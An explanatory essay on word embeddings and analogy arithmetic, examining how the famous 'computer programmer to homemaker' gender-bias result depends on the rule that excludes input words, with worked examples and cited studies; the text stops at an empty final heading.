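# Word analogies as a test for gender bias in word embeddings, and how they mislead

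## What are word embeddings, and why were analogies used to look for gender bias in them?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns these numbers from the words that occur near each word in a large body of text. Embeddings are useful in software that has to treat related words alike, such as web search or question answering. In 2016, researchers reported that a popular embedding completes the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" with "homemaker", and people have quoted that answer ever since as proof that the vectors are sexist.

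### How a word gets its vector

In the 1950s, the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar sentences.

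The simplest way to turn company into numbers is to count it. Jurafsky and Martin take the text of Wikipedia and count how often certain words turn up near others:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow that starts at zero and points somewhere in space. Two words are alike, on this picture, if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

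cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. "Information" scores 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Dividing by length matters because frequent words have larger counts and so longer arrows. The counts for "digital" are about half as large as those for "information", but their proportions are similar, and the cosine depends only on the proportions. Many researchers first scale every vector to length 1 (unit length), which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

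A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest cosine to it. The project page for Google's *word2vec*, the best-known embedding software, lists Spain (0.679), Belgium (0.666) and the Netherlands (0.652) as the three nearest neighbours of "france". The cosine measures only a loose kind of similarity, in that writers use these words in the same sort of sentence as "France" even though they mean different things.

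### word2vec, GloVe and the Google News vectors

Vectors of raw counts are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. The embeddings in this debate are much shorter, typically a few hundred numbers per word, and a program learns them by trial and correction. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two training methods in word2vec. The continuous bag of words method predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word.

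In the common version of skip-gram, every word starts with a random vector. When the program reads "apricot jam" in the text, it moves the vectors of "apricot" and "jam" slightly closer together, and moves "apricot" slightly away from a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". After billions of these adjustments, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. People keep the vectors and discard the predictions the program was trained to make. No single number in a vector has a clear meaning.

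A year later, *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced a method of the same name, which starts by counting how often words occur near each other across the whole body of text. The paper compares "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. The ratio is close to 1 for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related to neither. Ratios far from 1 therefore mark the words that distinguish "ice" from "steam", and Pennington and colleagues designed the training so that the difference between two word vectors captures these ratios. By the same logic, the difference between the vectors of "woman" and "man" should reflect which words occur more often near one than near the other, so it is a reasonable place to look for gender in an embedding.

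Most of the experiments on gender analogies used a pretrained embedding that Google published alongside word2vec. It has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, and was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. According to a note by Mikolov, reproduced in Cultural Cartography's *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, it was trained with the continuous bag of words method in about nine hours. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) had described a way to find words that occur together unusually often, such as "Toronto Maple Leafs", and treat each group as one unit, which is how "computer programmer" can have its own vector.

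### King, man, woman, queen

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives an offset, the step from the first word to the second. Suppose, for illustration, that each vector had only two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, with man = (1, 3), woman = (1, −3), king = (6, 3) and queen = (6, −3). The offset from man to woman is woman − man = (0, −6). Adding it to king gives (6, −3), which is queen.

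*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that similar relationships between words roughly correspond to similar differences between their vectors, although real vectors have no number for royalty and nobody had designed them to work this way. The difference between "apples" and "apple" is close to the difference between "cars" and "car", and king − man + woman gives a vector very near queen. The paper's vectors predate word2vec and came from a recurrent neural network, a program that reads text in order and predicts the next word. It was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, with no instruction in grammar or meaning.

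This was exciting because a model trained to predict words had learned a relation that linguists might have expected to write down by hand, and simple addition and subtraction could recover it. The measured results were more modest than the famous example of king and queen. On 8,000 questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time. That was impressive, since guessing succeeds in a small fraction of a percent of cases and an older method on the same text reached 16.5% at best. But all 8,000 questions were about grammar, so the king and queen example did not count towards the score.

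The word2vec paper by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues made gender part of how embeddings were scored. Its test has 19,544 questions in fourteen categories, including "man-woman", which uses pairs like brother and sister or grandson and granddaughter. The program computes the target point, returns the nearest word other than the three in the question, and gets credit only for an exact match. Researchers soon used the test to compare embeddings, and Pennington and colleagues reported a score of 75% as a main result for GloVe. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) suggest that the choice of analogies to demonstrate word2vec reflects how much people value analogy in understanding the world.

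Tests of this kind have right answers chosen in advance. The female counterpart of "brother" is "sister", and the vectors either lead to it or they don't. "Computer programmer" has no separate female counterpart, so the answer to a question about it has to be interpreted rather than scored as right or wrong. People began interpreting such answers in 2015.

### From a test of quality to a test of bias

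The earlier of two attempts was a blog post for humanities scholars, *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015). Schmidt trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from ratemyprofessors.com and used the offset she − he as a direction for gender. "Jerk" leaned strongly towards "he", while "ditzy" and "flighty" leaned towards "she". To see what the language of the reviews would look like without gender, Schmidt then subtracted from every vector its components along he − she and man − woman. This moved "guy" from the 1,826th nearest word to "she" to about the sixth.

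Schmidt used the altered vectors to find what the post calls gendered synonyms, by matching words on the male side with their closest partners on the female side. In 377 pairs, each word was the other's best match. Pairs high on the list include "man" and "woman" and "uncle" and "aunt", but also "genius" and "goddess", "surgeon" and "nurse", and "philosophy" and "sociology". The top hundred also pairs "fungi" with "microbes" and "heap" with "piles", which suggests some caution in reading student attitudes into the list, since a procedure that looks for a partner for every word will find many. Schmidt also wrote that gender in a vector space is "not the real thing".

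The next year, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues published the version that became famous, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They worked mainly with the Google News vectors and credited Schmidt with identifying the bias independently. They called embeddings "blatantly sexist" and complained that none of the hundreds of papers on embeddings had mentioned this.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" argues roughly as follows. The success of analogies like king and queen is evidence that offsets between vectors represent relationships between words. The vectors are learned only from which words occur together in text. The arithmetic that correctly gives "queen" also gives "homemaker" for "computer programmer", and "nurse" for "doctor" when the question runs from father to mother. The sexism must therefore have been implicit in the text, and training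 carried it over into the vectors. We would need a reason to accept the pleasant analogies as knowledge but dismiss the unpleasant ones as noise. The paper also reports that "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lie furthest towards "she" among occupation words, and that American crowd workers judged whether longer lists of analogies reflected stereotypes.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give a good reason for looking for sexism in word vectors rather than counting which words stand next to each other in the text. Such counts are misleading because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is far more frequent than "male quarterback", so a naive count would make nursing seem more masculine than playing quarterback. nlpers' *language bias and black sheep* (June 2016), a researcher's blog post,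 calls this the "black sheep problem", because anyone who guessed the colour of sheep from written English would probably conclude that nearly all of them are black.

Embeddings can sometimes get around this because training uses the words that occur near each word. "Nurse" and "female" may end up close if both occur near the same other words, even if they rarely appear side by side. In the Google News vectors, "nurse" is indeed closer to "female" than to "male". This is an advantage of vectors over raw counts, but it doesn't by itself justify using analogies, because the comparison needs only two cosines.

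### Three things called bias

"Bias" in this literature can refer to a pattern in the text, such as articles that mention women mostly in connection with homes and children. It can also refer to a pattern in the vectors, such as "nurse" lying closer to "woman" than to "man". Or it can mean that a system that uses the vectors treats people unfairly. In an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a search engine ranks the web pages of two computer science students, which are identical except that one carries the name John and the other Mary. The search engine puts John's page first because the embedding places male names closer to computing terms.

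Discussions of the homemaker example tend to shift between these meanings of bias. The completion comes from the vectors, but Bolukbasi and colleagues take it as a sign of what is in the text, and then as a warning about what search engines and other software may do. Each inference could be wrong. Counts from a finite body of text are somewhat accidental, as they acknowledge, so not every quirk of the vectors corresponds to an attitude of the writers. The search engine with John and Mary is hypothetical, and whether a real one would rank the pages that way depends on everything else in it. Text also represents the world poorly, as the sheep example shows, so even a faithful record of the text need not match who actually works as a nurse. These problems don't show that the vectors are unbiased, but evidence for one sort of bias needs further support before it counts as evidence for another.

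The homemaker analogy is still cited ten years later, although today's language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, while word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026), a study of how a Dutch language model handles sentences like "she is a plumber", cites the analogy as having shown that word2vec captured gender stereotypes. Social scientists also still use word vectors. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reviews studies that use them to recover gender stereotypes from large amounts of text, including one in which Bailey, Williams and Cimpian found that online language associates the concept of "person" more with men than with women.

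Those findings rest on measurements of many words, but "homemaker" is a single word that a program picked from a very large vocabulary, using a fixed rule, to complete an analogy somebody chose. What can we learn about the vectors from such a completion?

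## How does a program complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X"?

Given a ("man"), b ("computer programmer") and c ("woman"), a program finds the answer, d, by adding and subtracting their three vectors and then searching the vocabulary for the word nearest to the result. The usual rule for finding d is the offset method of Mikolov and colleagues, now called 3CosAdd. The name comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014), which showed that the method amounts to adding and subtracting three cosines.

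### 3CosAdd step by step

1. Scale every vector in the vocabulary to length 1.
2. Compute the target, b − a + c.
3. Compute the cosine between the target and the vector of every word in the vocabulary.
4. Strike out the input words a, b and c.
5. Return the word with the highest cosine among the rest.

Mikolov and colleagues point out that there may be no word exactly at the target, so the program takes the nearest one. It therefore always gives an answer, even if the vocabulary has no female counterpart of "computer programmer". A reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether it is a true counterpart, as "queen" is of "king".

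The rule that excludes the input words as answers is easy to overlook. The word2vec paper by Mikolov and colleagues mentions it only once, in parentheses. The software library gensim automatically applies it and scales the vectors to length 1, as Gordon Mohr explained in the forum thread *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?* (2021).

The link to three cosines takes one line of algebra. By the definition of the cosine,

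cos(d, b − a + c) = d · (b − a + c) / (|d| |b − a + c|)

All the word vectors have length 1, so |d| drops out and the dot product of any two words is simply their cosine. Multiplying out the top gives

cos(d, b − a + c) = [cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)] / |b − a + c|

The length of the target, |b − a + c|, doesn't depend on the candidate d, so dividing every candidate's score by it leaves the ranking unchanged. The program therefore looks for a word that is similar to "computer programmer" and "woman" but not to "man". Levy and Goldberg find this description much less puzzling than adding and subtracting meanings, and it also makes the answer "homemaker" less mysterious.

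### A worked example

Here is the rule applied to "man is to king as woman is to X". The vectors are invented. Each has three numbers, standing for royalty, maleness and being an ordinary person, and each already has length 1. (To scale a vector, divide it by its length: (0, 7, 24) has length 25 and becomes (0, 0.28, 0.96), the vector for "man" below.) The target is

king − man + woman = (0.80, 0.36, 0.48) − (0, 0.28, 0.96) + (0, −0.28, 0.96) = (0.80, −0.20, 0.48)

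| candidate d | invented vector | cos(d, king) | cos(d, man) | cos(d, woman) | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0.80, 0.36, 0.48) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| queen | (0.48, −0.80, 0.36) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| prince | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| woman | (0, −0.28, 0.96) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| aunt | (0, −0.80, 0.60) | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
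| man | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The score is the first cosine minus the second plus the third, so "queen" gets 0.27 − 0.12 + 0.57 = 0.72. Dividing the scores by the length of the target, about 0.95, turns them into cosines to the target (0.84 for "king", 0.75 for "queen") without changing their order. "King" comes first, but it is an input word, so the program excludes it and returns "queen". "Prince" is far more similar to "king" than "queen" is, but it scores lower than "queen" because it is also similar to "man" and not very similar to "woman".

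*Word2Vec* (Church, 2017) gives real figures for the same query. "Queen" has a cosine of 0.65 to "king", 0.32 to "woman" and 0.17 to "man". Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.80, compared with 0.70 for "monarch" and 0.67 for "princess". Church's final scores for the three words are 0.71, 0.62 and 0.59. Each is the earlier figure divided by about 1.13, as expected if that is the length of the target vector. "Kings" is lower in the top ten, with a cosine of 0.71 to "king" but only 0.06 to "woman". Church counts only two of the ten words as feminine and singular, but classifies "queen consort" as masculine.

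Church also measured how often the top answer is right with the Google News vectors. It was right 85% of the time for family words like "uncle" and "aunt", but 1% of the time on 190 questions adapted from the SAT, the American college entrance test, such as "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to hypocrisy". The rule works best where the language has regular pairs.

### Why anyone expects this to produce analogies

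The arithmetic is much older than word2vec. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, trace it to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed it in 1973 as a model of how people solve problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to X". In their model, concepts are points in a space, and X is the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the three given concepts.

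Researchers dispute whether people think this way. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found in 2020 that cruder rules, such as picking a word similar to the third one, accounted better for the full range of answers people give. Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had people rate a large sample of the answers. Answers from five of the six models were rated higher on average than the human answers, and a closer fit to the parallelogram helped predict the advantage. So the rule may describe good analogies better than it describes how people produce them. Researchers have also started to look for parallelograms inside language models. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tests whether Athens − Greece equals Beijing − China in the vectors a model computes internally.

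This is some support for the rule, but it comes from problems where a rater can work out the relation and check the answer against it. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" doesn't specify the relation. It could be "typical job of", "female word for" or something else, and the program has no way of choosing between them.

### 3CosMul

When cosines are added, one large term can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg show this with "London is to England as Baghdad is to X". The answer should be "Iraq", but 3CosAdd returns "Mosul", a large Iraqi city. Neither word is very similar to "England" in their embedding (0.153 for "Iraq" and 0.130 for "Mosul"), so the fact that Iraq is a country and Mosul isn't has little effect on the result. The cosine to "Baghdad" determines the answer, and it is higher for "Mosul" (0.755) than for "Iraq" (0.631).

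Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides instead. It chooses the d with the highest

cos(d, b) · cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 guards against division by zero. Ratios now matter rather than differences, so a small cosine that is somewhat larger than another small cosine can tip the balance. "Iraq" scores 0.736 and "Mosul" 0.691.

Cosines in an embedding can be negative, which would distort a product, so Levy and Goldberg say they first replace each cosine x by (x + 1)/2. The scores they print for "Iraq" and "Mosul" omit this step. With it, "Mosul" again scores higher than "Iraq", by about 0.87 to 0.83. The example explains the idea well enough, but it doesn't show what the rule does with an embedding.

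The embedding's accuracy rose modestly, from 62.7% to 66.7% on the word2vec paper's analogy test, known as the Google test, and from 54.0% to 59.1% on the older grammar test. Many of the remaining errors were words that kept recurring. "Fresno" was a wrong answer 82 times to questions about cities and their states, and 39% of all the embedding's errors were words given wrongly at least ten times for the same relation. A strange completion may therefore appear because the word lies in the middle of its category, and have little to do with the particular question.

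The two rules give the same answers to the famous gender queries. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran three of these queries on the Google News vectors. Both rules gave "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X", "gynecologist" for "man is to doctor as woman is to X", and "nurse" for "he is to doctor as she is to X".

### Generating pairs from she and he

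With either rule, somebody has to think of the word b. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a more systematic search, so they wrote a pair generator that starts from nothing but the base pair "she" and "he". It scores every pair of words x and y by

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

A high score means the offset from x to y points in nearly the same direction as the offset from "she" to "he", so one reads the pair as "she is to x as he is to y".

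For this search, Bolukbasi and colleagues took only the 50,000 most frequent entries from the full vocabulary of 3 million. They then removed any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation, and any with 20 or more characters. The remaining 26,377 words form about 348 million pairs. The generator lists the highest-scoring pairs and uses each word no more than once on the "she" side.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried the natural extension of 3CosAdd, which ranks pairs by how closely the two offsets match in both length and direction. Leaving aside pairs with words like "sister", it produced "seventh" and "sixth", "east" and "west", and "thousands" and "tens", most of which have no visible connection with gender. Their own formula, which compares only the directions and limits the distance between the two words to δ, produced "petite" and "lanky", "nurse" and "surgeon", and "cupcakes" and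 "pizzas".

Comparing only the directions between words, with no limit on distance, also works poorly. Levy and Goldberg tried such a rule on the Google test, and it got 14.5% right, compared with 62.7% for 3CosAdd. The rule doesn't keep the answer close to the given word, so its female counterpart for "king" will be feminine but not necessarily royal. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that, with such a rule, the best "she" partner for the vast majority of words is "her". For example, the most striking difference between "carrot" and "her" is probably that "her" is far more feminine, so the step from "carrot" to "her" runs in roughly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she".

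Bolukbasi and colleagues set δ, the maximum distance between the two words in a pair, to 1. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between x and y is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5, or an angle of at most 60 degrees. This is quite strict. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) drew 100,000 random pairs from the Google News vectors and found an average cosine of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Every pair on the generator's list therefore consists of two unusually similar words. The only reason Bolukbasi and colleagues give for choosing 1 is that it "often works well in practice". They add that a smaller limit yields near-synonyms and a larger one yields vaguer, more "creative" pairs.

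### What the crowd made of the pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed the top 150 pairs to workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Ten workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The paper reports that at least five of the ten workers judging a pair found it appropriate in 72 cases and stereotyped in 29, or 19%.

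| pair (she – he) | votes for "appropriate" | votes for "stereotype" |
|---|---|---|
| midwife – doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing – carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse – surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| softball – baseball | 4 | 8 |
| cupcakes – pizzas | 1 | 6 |
| queen – king | 10 | 0 |
| waitress – waiter | 10 | 1 |
| ovarian cancer – prostate cancer | 10 | 0 |
| convent – monastery | 8 | 3 |
| wonderful – great | 0 | 1 |
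| kinda – guy | 1 | 0 |

The figure of 29 looks slightly too low. In the paper's list of votes, 29 pairs have at least six votes for "stereotype" and another nine have exactly five, so the count seems to be based on a stricter cutoff than the text describes. Between 40 and 50 pairs, such as "kinda" and "guy", received neither label.

These votes are better evidence than a researcher's own impression of a list. But the questionnaire gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype, so workers who had just read it were unlikely to miss "nurse" and "surgeon". More importantly, they were judging the pairs, not the vectors. A worker can recognise a stereotype in "softball" and "baseball" without knowing whether the embedding paired those words because of gender or because they are similar sports.

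Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the votes to check their debiasing method, and the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%. The drop suggests that gender did play a part in the original list, but it is also roughly what one would expect, because the generator searches along the direction that the debiasing removes from most words.

### Where the homemaker example came from

"Computer programmer" and "homemaker" are not among the 150 pairs, and no crowd worker voted on them. The generator could not have produced them because its vocabulary stopped at the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News vectors, and Nissim and colleagues found that "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. The example in the title came from 3CosAdd. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the generator's restrictions and gave its formula the same query, it returned "schoolteacher".

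So the systematic search and the votes support other pairs, not the best-known example. That example comes from a query somebody chose to ask, under a rule that prevented the program from answering "computer programmer".

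## What if the program may repeat a word from the question?

The standard code cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with "doctor", because it excludes the input words from the possible answers. It returns another word even if "doctor" has the highest score. A query with this rule is called constrained, and one without it is called unconstrained.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the rule in an appendix. For many queries, they write, the word closest to the target is the given word, so the definition excludes it. They add that the next-best word is often very similar to the given one, and that in most of these cases the program produces two opposite analogies. It might report that man is to doctor as woman is to physician, and also that man is to physician as woman is to doctor, but these can't both reflect something about gender. They treat this as a weakness of 3CosAdd,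 the method behind the example in their title.

The rule against repeating an input word made sense in the test by Mikolov and colleagues, where it started, because every question there expects four different words. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, grants that a person who understands the task would probably rule out the input words too. But if the programmer builds this knowledge into the code, a correct answer is weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged. The rule is also a problem for "doctor" because the given word may well be the right answer.

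### The famous queries without the rule

Nissim and colleagues changed the code of word2vec, gensim and Bolukbasi and colleagues so that it could return input words, and ran the best-known gender queries again on the Google News vectors. 3CosAdd and 3CosMul again agreed with each other:

| query | constrained answer | unconstrained answer |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to X | gynecologist | doctor |
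| he is to doctor as she is to X | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to X | homemaker | computer programmer |

So "homemaker" was never the word nearest to the target. "Computer programmer" was nearer, and the code had struck it out.

The formula behind the pair generator, by contrast, still returns "nurse" for the query with "he" and "she" after Nissim and colleagues lift the restrictions. The comparison with "doctor" isn't fair, because "doctor" can't win under that formula. The offset from "doctor" to itself has length zero and so no direction to compare. In practice the code gives "doctor" a score of 0, which puts it last.

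According to Nissim and colleagues, the rule against repeating a word from the question was not common knowledge even among researchers in the field, and the response to the first version of their paper confirmed this. A reader who takes "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" at face value assumes that the program considered "doctor" and rejected it.

### What would the unbiased answer be?

Nissim and colleagues build their main argument on this point. To call an answer biased, one must be able to say what an unbiased answer would have been. For "he is to actor as she is to X", that answer is clearly "actress". For "man is to doctor as woman is to X", it depends on what the question means. If the question is about word forms, the answer is "doctor", since English uses the same word for both sexes. If it is about meaning, no single answer is correct, though "doctor" is arguably the best one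 there too. Either way, the rule forbids the natural unbiased answer. They conclude that nobody should put such a query to a program that can't repeat a word from the question, and that anyone who does shouldn't blame the embedding for failing to return "doctor".

One could reply that an analogy needs four different terms by definition. Nissim and colleagues cite a formal definition by the computer scientist Peter Turney that has this consequence. But they also list ordinary cases in which repetition is correct:

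- "Walk is to walked as read is to read." The two forms of "read" sound different, but they have the same spelling, and an embedding has one vector per spelling. "Split" works the same way.
- "France is to Paris as Singapore is to Singapore", where the country and its capital share a name.
- "Cat is to animal as dog is to animal."
- "Silver is to gold as bronze is to silver", where each medal is followed by the next better one.

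"Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is most like the sentence about cats and dogs, because in both, two different things have the same relation to a third.

Such cases turn up in real tests. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, tested the Google News vectors on BATS, a set of forty relations with fifty word pairs each. On its general-knowledge questions, which include countries and their languages and things and their colours, accuracy was 19.8% with the rule and 20.3% without it. The difference is tiny, but it means the rule must have blocked some correct answers. Removing the rule can only add a correct answer where the right answer is an input word, because any other word that ranks first in the whole vocabulary would also rank first with the input words excluded.

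I think the argument about the unbiased answer is right as far as "doctor" goes, but it doesn't dispose of "nurse" entirely.

After Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased the vectors, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to X" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Their debiasing makes every gender-neutral word equally similar to "she" and "he", so those two cosines cancel in the 3CosAdd score and only the similarity to "doctor" counts. "Physician" is therefore roughly the answer that similarity alone would give, and "nurse" beat it in the original vectors because "nurse" leans further towards "she". The constrained query leaves room for a neutral answer of sorts, and the choice of "nurse" over "physician" has something to do with gender, but it doesn't mean that "nurse" scored higher than "doctor", which the query excludes.

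### Why the answer "doctor" does not prove fairness

Nissim and colleagues call the unconstrained answers "arguably less biased," but they insist throughout that embeddings do contain human biases. A good way to test whether these answers show that embeddings are unbiased is to let the program repeat words from the question in analogies that have nothing to do with stereotypes.

When the program was allowed to repeat a word from the question, Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy on the Google test fell from 0.74 to 0.21 for 3CosAdd and from 0.75 to 0.47 for 3CosMul. Typical wrong answers were "man is to king as woman is to king" and "short is to shorter as new is to new". The answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" therefore doesn't show that the vectors treat male and female doctors alike. By the same reasoning, "man is to king as woman is to king" would show that they don't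 distinguish kings from queens, which nobody believes.

Linzen had measured how often the program repeats a word from the question when allowed to, using word2vec embeddings trained on web pages and Wikipedia. For questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to X", the program returned the word it started from ("scream") in 93% of cases and the second word ("debugging") in another 5%, so it almost never returned a new word. Gender queries can be put in the same form. 3CosAdd adds both b and c, so swapping them changes nothing, and "man is to doctor as woman is to X" has the same target as "man is to woman as doctor is to X". In the second form, the program starts from "doctor" and adds the offset from "man" to "woman".

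The same thing happens with GloVe. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested GloVe vectors of several sizes on the Google questions:

| numbers per vector | accuracy, constrained | accuracy, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 19.4% |

The largest vectors do best when the program is barred from repeating a word from the question, but worst when it is allowed to. When the program wrongly repeated a word, 99% of the time that word was the partner of the correct answer, such as "king" where the answer should be "queen".

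A program that answers "doctor" is repeating a word from the question, as it does with nearly every question. It would probably give the same answer whether or not the embedding associated doctors with men.

### How far must a word lean to beat the given word?

A short derivation explains why the given word is so hard to beat. With vectors of length 1, the 3CosAdd score of a candidate d can be written as

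d · b + d · (c − a)

The first term is the similarity of d to the given word. The second is its gender projection, which measures how far d leans towards "woman" rather than "man". For the given word b, the first term is b · b = 1, the highest possible value, so its score is

1 + b · (c − a)

The candidate d wins only if its score is higher. Rearranging gives

(d − b) · (c − a) > 1 − cos(b, d)

To score higher than b, d must lean towards "woman" more than b does, and the difference must be greater than the amount by which d falls short of perfect similarity to b. Even a word that leans heavily towards "woman" can score lower than b if it isn't similar enough to b.

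For the famous example, Zhang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.50 between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". The unconstrained query would therefore return "homemaker" only if that word leaned towards "woman" by 0.50 more than "computer programmer" does. That gap is more than nine times the standard deviation of 0.053 that Zhang and colleagues found when they computed gender projections for about 48,000 frequent words with ten different base pairs. If an embedding placed "homemaker" 0.3 further towards "woman" than "computer programmer", that would be an extreme stereotype by this standard, but the query would still return "computer programmer".

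We can also express the condition as an angle. The dot product on the left is the product of the lengths of the two offsets and the cosine between them. By the distance formula given earlier, d − b has length √(2 − 2cos(b, d)), and likewise for c − a. Dividing by both lengths gives

cos(d − b, c − a) > ½ √[(1 − cos(b, d)) / (1 − cos(a, c))]

"Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, which gives these thresholds:

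| cosine between b and d | the offsets need a cosine above |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.77 (as similar as "man" and "woman") | 0.50 |
| 0.65 ("king" and "queen") | 0.62 |
| 0.50 ("computer programmer" and "homemaker") | 0.74 |
| 0.13 (two random words, on average) | 0.97 |

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that the offsets of ten ordinary gender pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", have an average cosine of about 0.5 with each other. For random word pairs, the average is 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so 0.5 is high. But the offset to "homemaker" would need to match the offset from "man" to "woman" much more closely than the offsets of undisputed gender pairs usually match.

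Even "queen" falls short. Church's figures, quoted earlier, put "queen" at 0.32 to "woman" and 0.17 to "man", so it leans towards "woman" by 0.15. They don't include the lean of "king", but the length of the target vector, about 1.13, lets us work it out:

|b − a + c|² = 3 − 2cos(a, b) + 2cos(b, c) − 2cos(a, c)

With a similarity of 0.77 between "man" and "woman", this makes "king" lean towards "man" by about 0.09. The difference between "queen" and "king" is then 0.24, but "queen" would need 0.35 to beat "king", so the best-known success of word vectors depends on the rule that excludes "king".

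The calculation also shows that the two offsets in Bolukbasi and colleagues' equation, man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker, differ more than the equation suggests. The left offset has a length of about 0.68 and the right 1.0. Because the unconstrained query returned "computer programmer", the cosine between the offsets is at most about 0.74 and could be far lower.

### Are the offsets too short?

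Schluter argues that the program repeats words because the two words of a pair often lie so close together that their difference is nearly zero. Adding that difference to "doctor" would leave the program at "doctor". Fournier and colleagues disagree. They argue that the offset from the other pair should be long enough to reach the right answer from b, because it is about as long as the offset from b to that answer. They derive essentially the condition above and conclude that the two offsets point in directions that are too different. On BATS, the average contribution from similar offsets was smaller than the distance the answer had to make up.

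The formula for the angle supports their general point. The threshold depends on the length of one offset compared with the other, and it is exactly 0.5 when the lengths are equal, however short they are. "Man" and "woman" are unusually similar, so the offset between them is short compared with the offset from "computer programmer" to "homemaker", and this raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.74. With "he" and "she", whose cosine is 0.61, the threshold for the same two occupations would be 0.57, which is easier to reach but still above the average for ordinary gender pairs.

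The recent paper *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* finds the same problem in language models. It allows the input words as answers, and the wrong answers are often input words, especially on grammatical tasks. Transforming vectors from the language model Llama-2-7b with the parts of the model that copy word meanings raises accuracy from 47% to 80% on analogies like the one with Athens and Greece. This is probably because the original vectors also contain information such as spelling, which makes two words differ in ways unrelated to the analogy. However, this test is easier than the ones above because the program chooses only among the words in the task, not from a whole vocabulary.

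Other researchers have kept the rule that excludes the three input words. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) applied it throughout a comparison of word2vec and GloVe with vectors from seven large language models on BATS. With 3CosAdd, OpenAI's ADA-002 got 41% right, word2vec 32% and LLaMA3 5%. Excluding the input words is a reasonable way to rank embeddings on a fixed task, but the scores don't measure how often the right word was the nearest when the input words are counted too.

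### What each version of the query can tell us

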